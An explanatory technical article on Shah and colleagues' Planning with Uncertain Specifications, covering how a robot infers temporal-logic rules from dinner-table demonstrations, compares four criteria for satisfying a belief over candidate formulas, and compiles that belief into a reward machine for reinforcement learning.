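# Ankit Shah's planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS)

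## Why a robot may be unsure which rules it was taught

Planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS) is a method for controlling a robot whose teacher has demonstrated a task without stating the rules. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2020) introduced the method with the example of setting a dinner table. If the teacher puts the dishes down before the cutlery in every demonstration, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether this is a social convention the teacher wants it to follow or the teacher just happened to reach for the dishes first. The robot may break a rule the teacher cares about if it ignores the order, but treating the order as a rule could needlessly exclude other good ways of setting the table.

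A *specification* is a statement of what counts as doing the task acceptably. In PUnS, the robot holds a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over a finite set of candidate specifications, and it plans using that whole distribution instead of a single best guess.

The lead author, Ankit Shah, earned his PhD at MIT in 2021 under Julie Shah, a co-author of the paper, and then became a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University. He described his aim in MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores* (2020): "The vision is to put programming in the hands of domain experts". He meant factory workers, or people at home, who know a task well but do not write code.

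### Rules about order, written as formulas

The robot needs candidate rules in an exact form to compare them. Shah and his co-authors write each one in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for rules about the order and timing of events.

LTL starts from atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at a given moment. The dinner table needs one for each object, so *plate* is true whenever the plate is in its proper place, and *fork* is true whenever the fork is. The designer supplies a labelling function that computes these truth values from the physical scene. A *trace* is the sequence of these truth values over one execution of the task. If somebody puts down the fork, then the plate, then the bowl, the trace is {fork}, {fork, plate}, {fork, plate, bowl}, which lists only the true propositions at each step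 and doesn't record how the hand moved between placements.

Besides the usual "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$), LTL has operators for time:

- $\mathbf{X}\,bowl$ ("next"): the bowl is in place at the next step.
- $\mathbf{F}\,bowl$ ("eventually"): the bowl is in place now or at some later step.
- $\mathbf{G}\,\neg touch$ ("always"): at no step does a hand come too close to the centrepiece.
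- $\neg bowl\ \mathbf{U}\ plate$ ("until"): the bowl stays off the table until the plate is there, and the plate does arrive at some point.

A robot partway through a task also needs to know which part of a formula it still has to satisfy. *Progression* tracks this by rewriting the formula after each time step into the formula that must hold from then on. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training software agents to follow LTL instructions, lists the rewriting rules. Under the rule for "until", $A\ \mathbf{U}\ B$ becomes true if $B$ held at the latest step, stays unchanged if only $A$ held, and becomes false if neither held. Under the rule for "eventually", $\mathbf{F}\,B$ becomes true once $B$ holds and otherwise stays unchanged.

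The specification $(\neg bowl\ \mathbf{U}\ plate) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,bowl$ requires the bowl to be placed eventually, but only after the plate. It progresses over the trace above as follows.

| The robot places | Propositions now true | What must hold from then on |
|---|---|---|
| the fork | fork | $(\neg bowl\ \mathbf{U}\ plate) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,bowl$ |
| the plate | fork, plate | $\mathbf{F}\,bowl$ |
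| the bowl | fork, plate, bowl | true: the task is done |

Placing the fork leaves the formula unchanged, because neither the plate nor the bowl is on the table yet. Placing the plate satisfies the ordering clause, so the only remaining requirement is to place the bowl. If the robot had placed the bowl right after the fork, $plate$ and $\neg bowl$ would both have been false at that step. The ordering clause would then have become false, making the whole formula false, and no later placement could have fixed that.

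Progression matters because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error technique that Shah and his co-authors use, works on a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward. The probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A rule about order does not fit this definition. A table with the plate and the bowl in place looks the same whichever came first, so a reward computed from the finished table would be the same whether the robot followed the rule or broke it.

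Penalising any state with a bowl and no plate works only if nothing leaves the table. If the robot places the plate and somebody removes it before the bowl arrives, the robot has kept the rule, yet the table looks the same as it would after a violation. Vaezipoor and colleagues add the progressed formula to the state, which then records both what is on the table and what remains to be done. The reward can again depend on the current state alone: +1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false.

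### From demonstrations to a belief

All of this assumes that somebody has the formula. PUnS instead takes candidate formulas and their probabilities from an earlier method, Bayesian specification inference, which Shah, Kamath and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula after the demonstrations is proportional to its *prior* (how plausible it was beforehand) times its *likelihood* (how well it accounts for what the teacher did).

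LTL allows infinitely many formulas, so the 2018 method searches only those that fit a template with three parts:

$$\varphi = \varphi_{global} \wedge \varphi_{eventual} \wedge \varphi_{order}$$

The global part lists things that must always hold, such as keeping clear of the centrepiece. The eventual part lists the subtasks to complete, each with a condition, such as "if the menu calls for a soup bowl, then eventually the bowl is in place". The order part lists pairs, each an "until" clause like the one above. Inference therefore means choosing which clauses go on each list. The designer must provide the propositions, the labelling function and the set of possible clauses in advance, and the robot will never give any probability to a rule that this set cannot express, however many demonstrations it sees. The template still yields about 20 million formulas for eight pieces and one centrepiece,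 even when each formula must put all eight pieces in a single fixed sequence.

The prior is defined by a procedure for generating random formulas. The procedure includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Shah and colleagues tried three ways of generating the orderings. The strictest puts every subtask into one random sequence. A looser one, the chains prior, also starts with a random sequence but cuts it at random places, so order matters only within each piece. The forest prior arranges the subtasks in branching trees, where each subtask must precede everything below it. In their experiments, it favored longer orderings than the chains prior did.

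The likelihood is harder, since the true probability of a demonstration depends on the habits of the person giving it, which nobody has modelled. Shah and colleagues use a stand-in. A formula with $N$ clauses allows $2^N$ patterns of true and false across those clauses, and in only one of them does every clause hold. If all patterns were equally likely, a demonstration would pass all $N$ tests by luck with probability $1/2^N$. A formula therefore earns a weight proportional to $2^N$ for each demonstration that satisfies it. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas with $N_1$ and $N_2$ clauses, the ratio of their likelihoods is

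$$\frac{2^{N_1}}{2^{N_2}} = 2^{N_1 - N_2}.$$

Each demonstration that satisfies both formulas multiplies the odds in favour of the one with three more clauses by $2^3 = 8$. After five demonstrations the factor is $8^5$, or 32,768, and after ten it is about a billion, which is enough to overturn a strong prior in favour of the simpler formula. The idea comes from the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's "size principle" for concept learning. When the data fit both a strict hypothesis and a loose one, they support the strict one more, because if only the loose one were true, it would be a coincidence that the data fit the strict one too.

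There is a good reason to favor formulas with more clauses. Shah and colleagues compared their likelihood with one that ignores the number of clauses, using simulated agents that visited four points in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The likelihood that ignores the number of clauses gave high probability to simple formulas. These required so little that every demonstration satisfied them, and they gave the learner very little information.

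The equal-odds assumption is crude, though, and gives long orderings much more credit than the independent evidence for them warrants. The order part counts every pair in a sequence, including pairs that follow from the others. If the plate precedes the small plate and the small plate precedes the bowl, the plate must precede the bowl, yet that third pair adds its own doubling. A full sequence of eight pieces contains 28 pairs.

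A demonstration that breaks a formula counts against it but does not eliminate it. The formula's weight for that demonstration falls from $2^N$ to a constant, ε. Shah and colleagues say they set ε so that one breaking demonstration cancels the contribution of four satisfying ones. A sampling algorithm then draws 10,000 formulas roughly in proportion to prior times likelihood, and the frequencies of the distinct formulas make up the belief. The formulas with nonzero probability are the belief's *support*.

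Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extended the method to executions that a teacher has labelled unacceptable. These examples give almost no reason to favour a stricter formula over a looser one that also rejects them. A formula with $N$ clauses can fail in $2^N - 1$ ways, so a bad execution that breaks it is hardly surprising, however long the formula is. The inference depends mainly on whether the formula rejects the execution, which makes negative examples a useful check on rules that are too loose.

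### Seventy-one table settings

Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table with eight pieces: a dinner plate, small plate, bowl, knife, fork, spoon, mug and water glass. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the demonstrators' wrists. The experimenters knew the *true formula*, the specification the teacher intends. Under this formula, the wrists must never come too close to the centrepiece, every piece the meal requires must reach its place, and the dinner plate must go down before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

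With the chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable candidates at every training-set size. With the forest prior, the inferred formulas included extra ordering rules. Even when the algorithm had all 71 demonstrations, its top formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon. No teacher had intended this rule, but only four of the demonstrations broke it.

Shah and colleagues class a rule as "extra" rather than incorrect if it over-constrains the task without causing wrong behaviour. That is fair for cutlery, because a robot that always puts the fork before the spoon still sets an acceptable table, even though it never uses half of the acceptable sequences. The rule would be a bigger problem if the fork were missing and the robot waited for it before placing the spoon.

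The fork rule's survival is odd if the penalty was as strong as described. The true formula has 12 clauses (one for the centrepiece, eight for the pieces and three for the ordered pairs), and the fork rule adds a 13th. Each of the 67 demonstrations that kept the rule favoured the longer formula by a factor of 2, or $2^{67}$ in all. But if one breach cancels four satisfying demonstrations, it divides the longer formula's likelihood by $2^{4 \times 13} = 2^{52}$, while the same demonstration multiplies the true formula's likelihood by $2^{12}$. Four breaches therefore favour the true formula by $2^{256}$, which should have far outweighed the $2^{67}$.

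The value printed for ε, about 103 for this table, may explain the discrepancy. Read as a penalty on a logarithmic scale, it is even harsher than the penalty described. Used directly as a weight in the likelihood ratio, it is mild. Each breach then counts against the longer formula by a factor of $2^{12}/103$, or about 40, and four breaches by a factor of about 2.5 million, far less than $2^{67}$. On that reading the fork rule wins, as it did in the experiment. This is a guess, and the sampler may instead have missed the better formula.

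The penalty set by ε applies only when a demonstration breaks a rule, so no choice of ε would help if a smaller training set contained no breaches. Ten demonstrations drawn at random from the 71 have a 54 per cent chance of including none of the four that broke the fork rule. The likelihood treats fork-before-spoon as a series of coin tosses, but it is more plausibly a habit, which can produce a long unbroken run without being a rule. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, acknowledge that learning from demonstrations alone can over-constrain a robot, and they address this by letting it ask the teacher. PUnS later planned with a belief learned from 30 demonstrations, which gave nonzero probability to 25 formulas.

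Demonstrations are no longer the obvious source of formulas, since large language models can now translate plain instructions into temporal logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a recent surge of such work. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one symbol at a time, with a success rate that the user chooses. When the language model cannot narrow a symbol down to one option, the system queries another model and, if that fails, the user. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text generator with a small classifier that runs on the robot's own hardware and picks the most probable answer to each of a set of questions about the instruction. Both systems return a single formula, so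 they have to decide how to treat the order of tasks before planning starts, even when an instruction such as "Put out the dishes and the cutlery" leaves that order as open as any demonstration does.

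## Four criteria for satisfying an uncertain specification

An execution of a task either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, but when the robot has a belief over several candidate formulas, one execution can satisfy some and break others. Suppose the robot gives 60 per cent probability to "all dishes before any cutlery" and 40 per cent to "all cutlery before any dishes". Whatever it does, it breaks at least one of the two, and LTL doesn't define what it means to satisfy the belief as a whole.

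A robot cannot satisfy every candidate formula when candidates conflict, and even when they don't, the task may not require it. The workshop abstract *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications* gives the example of a driver who comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. Crossing the solid centreline to pass breaks a rule, yet a careful driver can do it safely. On this view, satisfying all the formulas is enough for safety but not necessary. In the PUnS paper, Shah and colleagues therefore offer four criteria, all of which they call "reasonable" readings of what it means to satisfy a belief. Each criterion converts an execution into a number for the robot to maximise.

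### Four ways to score an execution

All four criteria use the function $s(\tau,\varphi)$, which is +1 if the trace $\tau$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$ and −1 if it does not.

The *most likely* criterion uses only the formula with the highest probability, $\varphi^*$:

$$J(\tau) = s(\tau,\varphi^*), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} P(\varphi)$$

*Maximum coverage* adds up the scores of all the formulas in the support, with equal weight:

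$$J(\tau) = \sum_{\varphi} s(\tau,\varphi)$$

An execution that satisfies $k$ of the $n$ formulas scores $k-(n-k) = 2k-n$, so the best execution satisfies the most formulas, whatever their probabilities. Shah and colleagues recommend this criterion when the formulas come from different experts and the robot should satisfy as many of them as it can.

*Minimum regret* weights each score by the formula's probability:

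$$J(\tau) = \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\, s(\tau,\varphi)$$

If the formulas an execution satisfies have total probability $p$, its score is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$. Maximising the score therefore maximises the probability of satisfying the true formula, provided the belief is sound. Shah and colleagues call this criterion the natural choice for a belief inferred from demonstrations.

The *chance constrained* criterion adds a number $\delta$, which the designer sets and which they describe as the maximum probability of failure. The planner ranks the formulas from most to least probable and keeps them, starting from the top, until their probabilities add up to at least $1-\delta$. It then scores the kept set, $\varphi^{\delta}$, as minimum regret would:

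$$J(\tau) = \sum_{\varphi \in \varphi^{\delta}} P(\varphi)\, s(\tau,\varphi)$$

With $\delta = 0$ the planner keeps every formula, and the criterion is the same as minimum regret. Once $\delta$ is large enough that only the top formula remains, it is the same as the most likely criterion. Shah and colleagues recommend this criterion and most likely when a few formulas hold most of the probability and a long tail holds the rest, because tracking fewer formulas takes less computation, which matters when time or hardware is limited.

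### When one rule contains another

To compare the criteria, Shah and colleagues trained simulated agents in a very small world. The agent starts in the centre and can move to any of four corners (T0, W0, W1 and W2) in one action. All the candidate rules forbid T0, but they differ in what they require of the other three corners. The paper sorts beliefs into four cases by how the sets of acceptable executions overlap.

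In case 1, the strictest rule is also the most probable, and an agent that follows it satisfies all the others. All four criteria therefore lead to the same behaviour.

In Case 2 the loosest rule is the most probable. Shah and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications*, a workshop poster, put numbers on a belief of this kind. Renumbered to match the paper's corners, and leaving out the ban on T0, its candidates are:

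- "visit W2", $\mathbf{F}\,W2$, with probability 0.8;
- "visit all three", $\mathbf{F}\,W0 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,W1 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,W2$, with probability 0.15;
- "visit W0, W1 and W2 in that order", $\mathbf{F}\,W2 \wedge (\neg W2\ \mathbf{U}\ W1) \wedge (\neg W1\ \mathbf{U}\ W0)$, with probability 0.05.

An agent that keeps to the order has also visited all three corners, and an agent that has visited all three has visited W2. The scores for three possible executions are as follows.

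| The agent visits | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret | Chance constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0, W1, W2 | +1 | +3 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| W1, W0, W2 | +1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| W2 only | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The three executions tie under the "most likely" criterion, so the agent has no reason to do more than visit W2. Only the ordered tour scores highest under maximum coverage and minimum regret, although the rule requiring it has a 5 per cent chance of being the true one.

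The exact probability, here 5 per cent, hardly matters. Under minimum regret, breaking a rule of probability $p$ adds a loss of $2p$, however small $p$ is. Nothing offsets this loss, because an execution that satisfies the strictest rule also satisfies the looser ones, and the score has no term for effort or lost freedom. The same is true of the dinner table, where "dishes before cutlery" is a stricter version of "any order". A robot that minimises regret will put the dishes down first even if it assigns only a 1 per cent chance to the teacher caring about the order.

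Discounting can make it optimal for an agent to break an unlikely rule even when it could satisfy every rule, an effect that Shah and colleagues do not discuss. Their agents multiplied a reward by 0.95 for each step of delay. Suppose a belief contains two rules, "visit W2" and "visit W1 before W2", and the stricter rule has probability $p$. Going straight to W2 settles both rules in one move, satisfying the first and breaking the second, and scores $1-2p$. Going through W1 scores 1 but takes a second move, so it is worth 0.95 by comparison. If $p$ is below 0.025, the discounting agent should go straight to W2. Case 2 has no such shortcut, because the agent collects its reward only when every rule is settled, and "visit all three" takes three moves in any order.

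The chance constrained criterion lets the designer deliberately drop the improbable rule. With these numbers, a $\delta$ below 0.05 keeps all three candidates. From 0.05 to just under 0.2, the planner drops the ordering rule, and from 0.2 only "visit W2" is left. The agent becomes less strict as the designer accepts more risk. The paper states the reverse, that the agent relaxes "as risk tolerance is decreased", which must be a slip.

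### When rules overlap or conflict

In Case 3 the candidates are "visit W0" (probability 0.4), "visit W1" (0.25) and "visit W2" (0.35). None contains another, but an agent can satisfy all of them by visiting all three corners. Agents trained with maximum coverage or minimum regret visited all three, in every possible order. Agents trained with the most likely criterion always visited W0 and only sometimes visited the other corners. With $\delta = 0.3$, the planner keeps "visit W0" and "visit W2", whose probabilities total 0.75, and drops "visit W1". Agents trained this way always visited W0 and W2, and only sometimes visited W1.

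An agent that visits only W0 and W2 scores $0.75-0.25 = 0.5$ under minimum regret, while one that makes the full tour scores 1. Every corner in this world is one move away, so adding W1 takes little effort and guards against the possibility that the task requires it. Apart from the effect of discounting, the full tour would have the same advantage in score if W1 were much farther away.

In Case 4, "visit W2" has probability 0.8, "visit W0 and never W2" has 0.15, and "visit W1 and never W2" has 0.05. (The paper prints the W1 formula twice and omits the W0 formula, but its prose describes them as different rules, and another poster, Shah and Shah's *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (2019), prints both correctly.) No execution can satisfy all three formulas, so the agent's serious options are to visit W2 or to visit both W0 and W1 while avoiding W2.

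| Plan | Maximum coverage | Minimum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Visit W2 | $1-1-1 = -1$ | $0.8-0.15-0.05 = 0.6$ |
| Visit W0 and W1, never W2 | $-1+1+1 = +1$ | $-0.8+0.15+0.05 = -0.6$ |

An agent that maximises coverage avoids W2. It satisfies two of the three rules but has an 80 per cent chance of failing at the task the teacher wanted. An agent that minimises regret goes to W2.

This makes maximum coverage awkward for the use that Shah and colleagues recommend. Suppose the probabilities are shares of a panel of 20 experts, of whom 16 want the agent to visit W2, three favour the W0 rule and one favours the W1 rule. Maximum coverage counts each distinct formula once, so the four dissenters, who hold two formulas between them, outweigh the 16 who share one. Counting each expert's formula separately would be the same as weighting by probability, which is minimum regret.

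Counting formulas also makes the result depend on how finely they are divided. Equal weighting is known in decision theory as the Laplace criterion, and Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates its weakness with an investor choosing a stock under three economic scenarios. Splitting one scenario into "with life on Mars" and "without life on Mars" changes which stock the investor should buy, although life on Mars affects none of the payoffs. The same can happen in Case 4 if "visit W2" is replaced with three variants that differ in a minor clause, all of which an agent satisfies by going straight to W2. Visiting W2 then scores $3-2 = +1$ on coverage and avoiding it scores −1, so the agent's choice flips. The choice under minimum regret stays the same, because the variants share the original 0.8 between them. Inference from demonstrations can easily produce such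 variants, since one extra ordering clause makes a new formula.

### Average regret and worst-case regret

The formula for minimum regret adds up satisfaction and has no term for regret. Shah and colleagues do not explain the name, but a short derivation shows that it fits in one sense of "regret".

Regret is the gap between what a decision-maker got and the best available result, judged after the uncertainty has gone. Let $V_\varphi(\pi)$ be the expected score on formula $\varphi$ of a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let $V^*_\varphi$ be the best score that any policy could get on that formula alone. The regret of $\pi$ under $\varphi$ is $V^*_\varphi - V_\varphi(\pi)$. Averaged over the belief, it is

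$$\sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\left[V^*_\varphi - V_\varphi(\pi)\right] = \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\,V^*_\varphi \;-\; \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\,V_\varphi(\pi).$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the policy, so the robot can reduce its average regret only by increasing the second sum, which is the expected value of the PUnS score. In Case 4 every rule is attainable on its own, so each $V^*_\varphi$ is 1. Visiting W2 then has an average regret of $1-0.6 = 0.4$, and avoiding it has an average regret of $1+0.6 = 1.6$. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, state the general result that minimising expected regret is equivalent to minimising expected cost.

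So "minimum regret" is ordinary expected-value maximisation under another name. Decision theorists who plan by regret often mean *minimax regret* instead, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. A minimax planner minimises the largest regret that any candidate could produce, without using probabilities. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) applies the idea to agents with uncertain rewards and describes it as a game in which an adversary sees the policy and picks the reward function that maximises its regret.

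Minimizing average regret and minimizing worst-case regret agree whenever some policy satisfies every candidate, since that policy has zero regret under both criteria. They differ in Case 4. If the agent always visits W2, its regret is 2 if either of the other candidates is true, and if it always avoids W2, its regret is 2 if "visit W2" is true. If it instead visits W2 with probability $q$ and otherwise visits both W0 and W1, its expected regret is $2(1-q)$ if "visit W2" is true and $2q$ if either of the others is. The larger of these is smallest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where both are 1, so a minimax planner would choose between the two options with equal probability.

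The coin halves the worst-case regret. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) similarly shows that the best randomised choice never has a higher worst-case expected regret than the best fixed one. But if the belief is right, the coin also raises the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.5, and the planner would toss the same coin even if "visit W2" had a probability of 0.999.

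Whether it is foolish to ignore the probabilities depends on how much they deserve trust. In PUnS they rest on the crude assumption that each extra clause doubles a formula's likelihood, which is a reason to favor minimax regret, since it doesn't use them. But minimax regret relies just as heavily on the list of candidate formulas. As Anderson and Zachary put it, planners may only be swapping arbitrary probabilities for an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In PUnS the list comes from 10,000 random samples, and a formula that appeared once would count as much for a minimax robot as one that appeared 8,000 times.

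Another well-known defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision, though this does little harm here. In Denœux's investment example, the investor's best choice has a maximum regret of 26 and the runner-up has 27. Adding a stock that pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the others raises the first figure to 30 and leaves the second at 27, so the investor switches to the runner-up. When formulas are either satisfied or not, a new option can change regret only by making some candidate easier to satisfy. If the robot could already satisfy each candidate with certainty, one at a time, the best score for each remains +1, so the regret of the existing options doesn't change.

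Savage's rule does handle impossible candidates well. If the fork is missing and one formula requires it, every plan scores −1 on that formula, so maximising the worst score would rank a good plan no higher than a useless one. Regret on the impossible formula is zero for every plan, so the formula doesn't affect how plans compare on either maximum or average regret. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, likewise warn that planning for the worst-case reward function can be overly pessimistic.

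### The risk level $\delta$

The name "chance constrained" promises a limit on the chance of failure. An ordinary chance constraint would require the formulas that an execution satisfies to have a total probability of at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sum_{\varphi\,:\,\tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi} P(\varphi) \;\geq\; 1-\delta$$

*Planning with SiMBA* (2022) uses a constraint of this type for robots whose location is uncertain. The proposition "the robot is in this region" counts as true only if its probability is at least $1-\alpha$, where the designer picks $\alpha$. Otherwise it counts as false, and a formula that requires it to be true remains unsatisfied.

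PUnS applies its threshold to the list of formulas before planning starts, and places no condition on the resulting execution. This causes no problem in Case 3, because the agent satisfies both of the rules it kept. It fails only if the dropped rule was the true one, which has probability 0.25, within the limit of 0.3. The same reasoning works whenever the agent can satisfy all the kept formulas together.

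In Case 4, with $\delta = 0.1$, the planner must keep rules with a total probability of at least 0.9. "Visit W2" has probability 0.8, so the planner also keeps "visit W0 and never W2", which brings the total to 0.95. These two rules contradict each other, so the agent can't satisfy both. Visiting W2 scores $0.8-0.15 = 0.65$ and visiting W0 instead scores −0.65, so the agent goes to W2. This breaks the W0 rule and the W1 rule that the planner dropped. Together they have probability 0.2, so the chance of failure is twice the maximum set by $\delta$.

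No plan could have done better, since no execution can satisfy more than 0.8. A planner with a real chance constraint would have reported that the limit was out of reach, and the designer could have gone back to the teacher. The designer can still infer this from the PUnS score. Satisfying both kept rules would have scored 0.95, so a best score of 0.65 means the agent had to break one of them.

Minimum regret is enough if the only aim is to keep the risk of breaking the true formula low. It selects the execution most likely to satisfy the true formula, so if any execution keeps the risk within a given limit, that one does. Setting a limit is useful when the designer also wants something else, such as a shorter route or more variety, and will accept a known amount of risk to get it.

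## Turning the belief into a planning problem, and the table-setting test

Each criterion scores a whole execution, but reinforcement learning needs a reward that depends only on the present state. Shah and colleagues therefore compile the belief into a *reward machine*, a finite-state machine that records task progress and issues rewards that depend on the history of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that delivers coffee to an office. The machine changes state when the agent picks up the coffee, and reaching the office earns a reward only after that change. The agent's location alone doesn't show whether it has already fetched the coffee, so the reward is determined from both the location and the machine's state.

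### One automaton for each formula

The PUnS paper works through a belief with two formulas, set in the world of four corners:

- $\varphi_1 = \mathbf{G}\,\neg T0 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,W2 \wedge (\neg W2\ \mathbf{U}\ W1)$, "never visit T0, and visit W1 before W2", with probability 0.3;
- $\varphi_2 = \mathbf{G}\,\neg T0 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,W2$, "never visit T0, and visit W2", with probability 0.7.

The compiler applies progression to each formula for every possible combination of truth values, and each distinct resulting formula becomes a state of a small automaton. The automaton for $\varphi_1$ has four states: the original formula, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg T0 \wedge \mathbf{F}\,W2$ once the agent has visited W1, $\mathbf{G}\,\neg T0$ once it has then visited W2, and "false" if it has broken a rule. The automaton for $\varphi_2$ has three, because it doesn't need to record whether the agent has visited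 W1.

This yields a reward only if every automaton has states in which the formula counts as decided. Shah and colleagues therefore accept only formulas that join a "safe" part to a "co-safe" part. A formula is co-safe if a finite trace can always verify it. For example, $\mathbf{F}\,W2$ stays true once the agent reaches W2. A formula is safe if a finite trace can always falsify it, as one visit to T0 falsifies $\mathbf{G}\,\neg T0$. In the inference method's template, the global part is safe and the other two parts are co-safe.

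No finite trace can prove that an agent will avoid T0 forever, so the compiler treats a formula as satisfied once only its safe part remains. While other formulas are undecided, a visit to T0 can still break the ban on going there. The run ends when every formula is decided, and after that the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid T0.

The restriction excludes rules such as "keep returning to the charging station", $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,charger$. No finite trace can show whether a robot satisfies this rule, because the robot could always stop returning or come back later. Shah and Shah list such rules, known as recurrence properties, as future work in their 2019 poster.

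### Combining the automata

The compiler then runs the automata side by side. A state of the combined machine is a list with one entry per formula, and all the entries progress on the same truth values. Four states for $\varphi_1$ and three for $\varphi_2$ allow 12 combinations, but most can't occur. An agent can't satisfy $\varphi_1$ and break $\varphi_2$, for example, because every execution that satisfies $\varphi_1$ also satisfies $\varphi_2$. So the compiler starts with the initial pair, tries every combination of truth values, and does the same from each new pair it reaches until it finds no more, which gives five states in total.

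| What the agent has done | $\varphi_1$ | $\varphi_2$ | Reward under minimum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited none of T0, W1 and W2 | undecided | undecided | 0 |
| Visited W1 | undecided | undecided | 0 |
| Visited W1, then W2 | satisfied | satisfied | $0.3+0.7 = 1.0$ |
| Visited W2 without W1 | broken | satisfied | $-0.3+0.7 = 0.4$ |
| Visited T0 | broken | broken | $-0.3-0.7 = -1.0$ |

In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of formulas, but overlap between the formulas reduces this number. For the three-rule belief in Case 2, Shah and Shah report automata with 5, 9 and 3 states. These allow 135 combinations, but the agent can reach only 11. The agent can have visited any of eight sets of corners, counting the empty set. Two of those sets, W0 with W1 and all three together, need two states each to record whether the agent kept to the required order.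 One more state records a visit to T0.

### When the machine pays

The criterion's score becomes the reward in the final states. The PUnS paper defines this step loosely. It gives each undecided formula a value of 0, puts these values into the criterion's sum, and concludes that the reward is zero outside the final states. That doesn't follow, because in Case 3 an agent that had visited W0 and W2 but not W1 would receive $0.4+0.35 = 0.75$ at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, shuttling between W0 and W2 forever would give a total discounted reward of $0.75/0.05 = 15$, while finishing the task gives a reward of 1 only once.

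In their later paper on interactive training, Shah and colleagues write out a rule that removes this problem. For minimum regret it is

$$R = \begin{cases} \sum_i P(\varphi_i)\, r_i & \text{if every formula is decided} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is formula $i$'s score of +1 or −1. The same paper recasts the two-formula example as table setting, with the bowl in place of W2, the plate in place of W1 and the fork as the forbidden object. (It has the implication backwards, stating that any execution satisfying the looser rule also satisfies the stricter one.)

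An ordinary reward machine can issue only fixed rewards, not random ones, a limit that *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) sets out to remove. PUnS can work within this limit because its compiler has already averaged the rewards over the belief. The reward of 0.4 for going straight to W2, for example, averages over a 70 per cent chance that the move is right and a 30 per cent chance that it breaks the teacher's rule.

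The explicit rule has a side effect that the papers don't discuss. Suppose a robot must place a plate, a bowl and a fork, and assigns probability 1/3 to each of the formulas "plate first", "bowl first" and "fork first". Any finished table satisfies one formula and breaks two, so it earns $1/3-2/3 = -1/3$. A robot that never places anything leaves every formula undecided and earns 0, so the best policy is to do nothing. Under the criterion itself, finishing the table is better, because an empty table fails all three formulas and scores −1. The compiled problem is therefore equivalent to the original only for executions that decide every formula. Adding 1 to every final reward would make finishing worthwhile.

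### Adding the robot's world

The reward machine tracks the rules but doesn't contain a model of what the robot's actions do. The last step combines it with the environment, an MDP without a reward, so that each state of the final problem pairs a machine state $\langle\varphi'\rangle$ with a physical state $x$. The probability of a transition is

$$T_{spec} = T_{\{\varphi\}}\big(\langle\varphi'_1\rangle, \langle\varphi'_2\rangle, f(x_2)\big) \times T_X(x_1, x_2, a)$$

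The second factor is the probability that action $a$ changes the physical state from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The labelling function $f$ turns $x_2$ into truth values, which determine the machine's next state. The first factor is therefore 1 if those values move the machine from $\langle\varphi'_1\rangle$ to $\langle\varphi'_2\rangle$ and 0 otherwise.

The designer must still write $f$. Krug and Neider (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that reward machines fit poorly with widely used reinforcement-learning software because each new environment and task requires this manual work. Their symbolic reward machines instead test the raw observation directly.

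### Learning from histories that did not happen

The result is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on it. Shah and colleagues used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what the step revealed:

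$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount.

Learning is slow when rewards arrive only at the end. The reward machine allows the learner to speed this up with a *counterfactual update*, which uses one real step to revise the estimates for every state of the machine. Suppose an agent with the two-formula belief goes to W0 and then to W2 without having visited W1, and earns 0.4. Without another trial, the learner can also work out that the same move from W0 to W2 would have earned 1.0 if the agent had visited W1 earlier, because the machine would have been in a different state.

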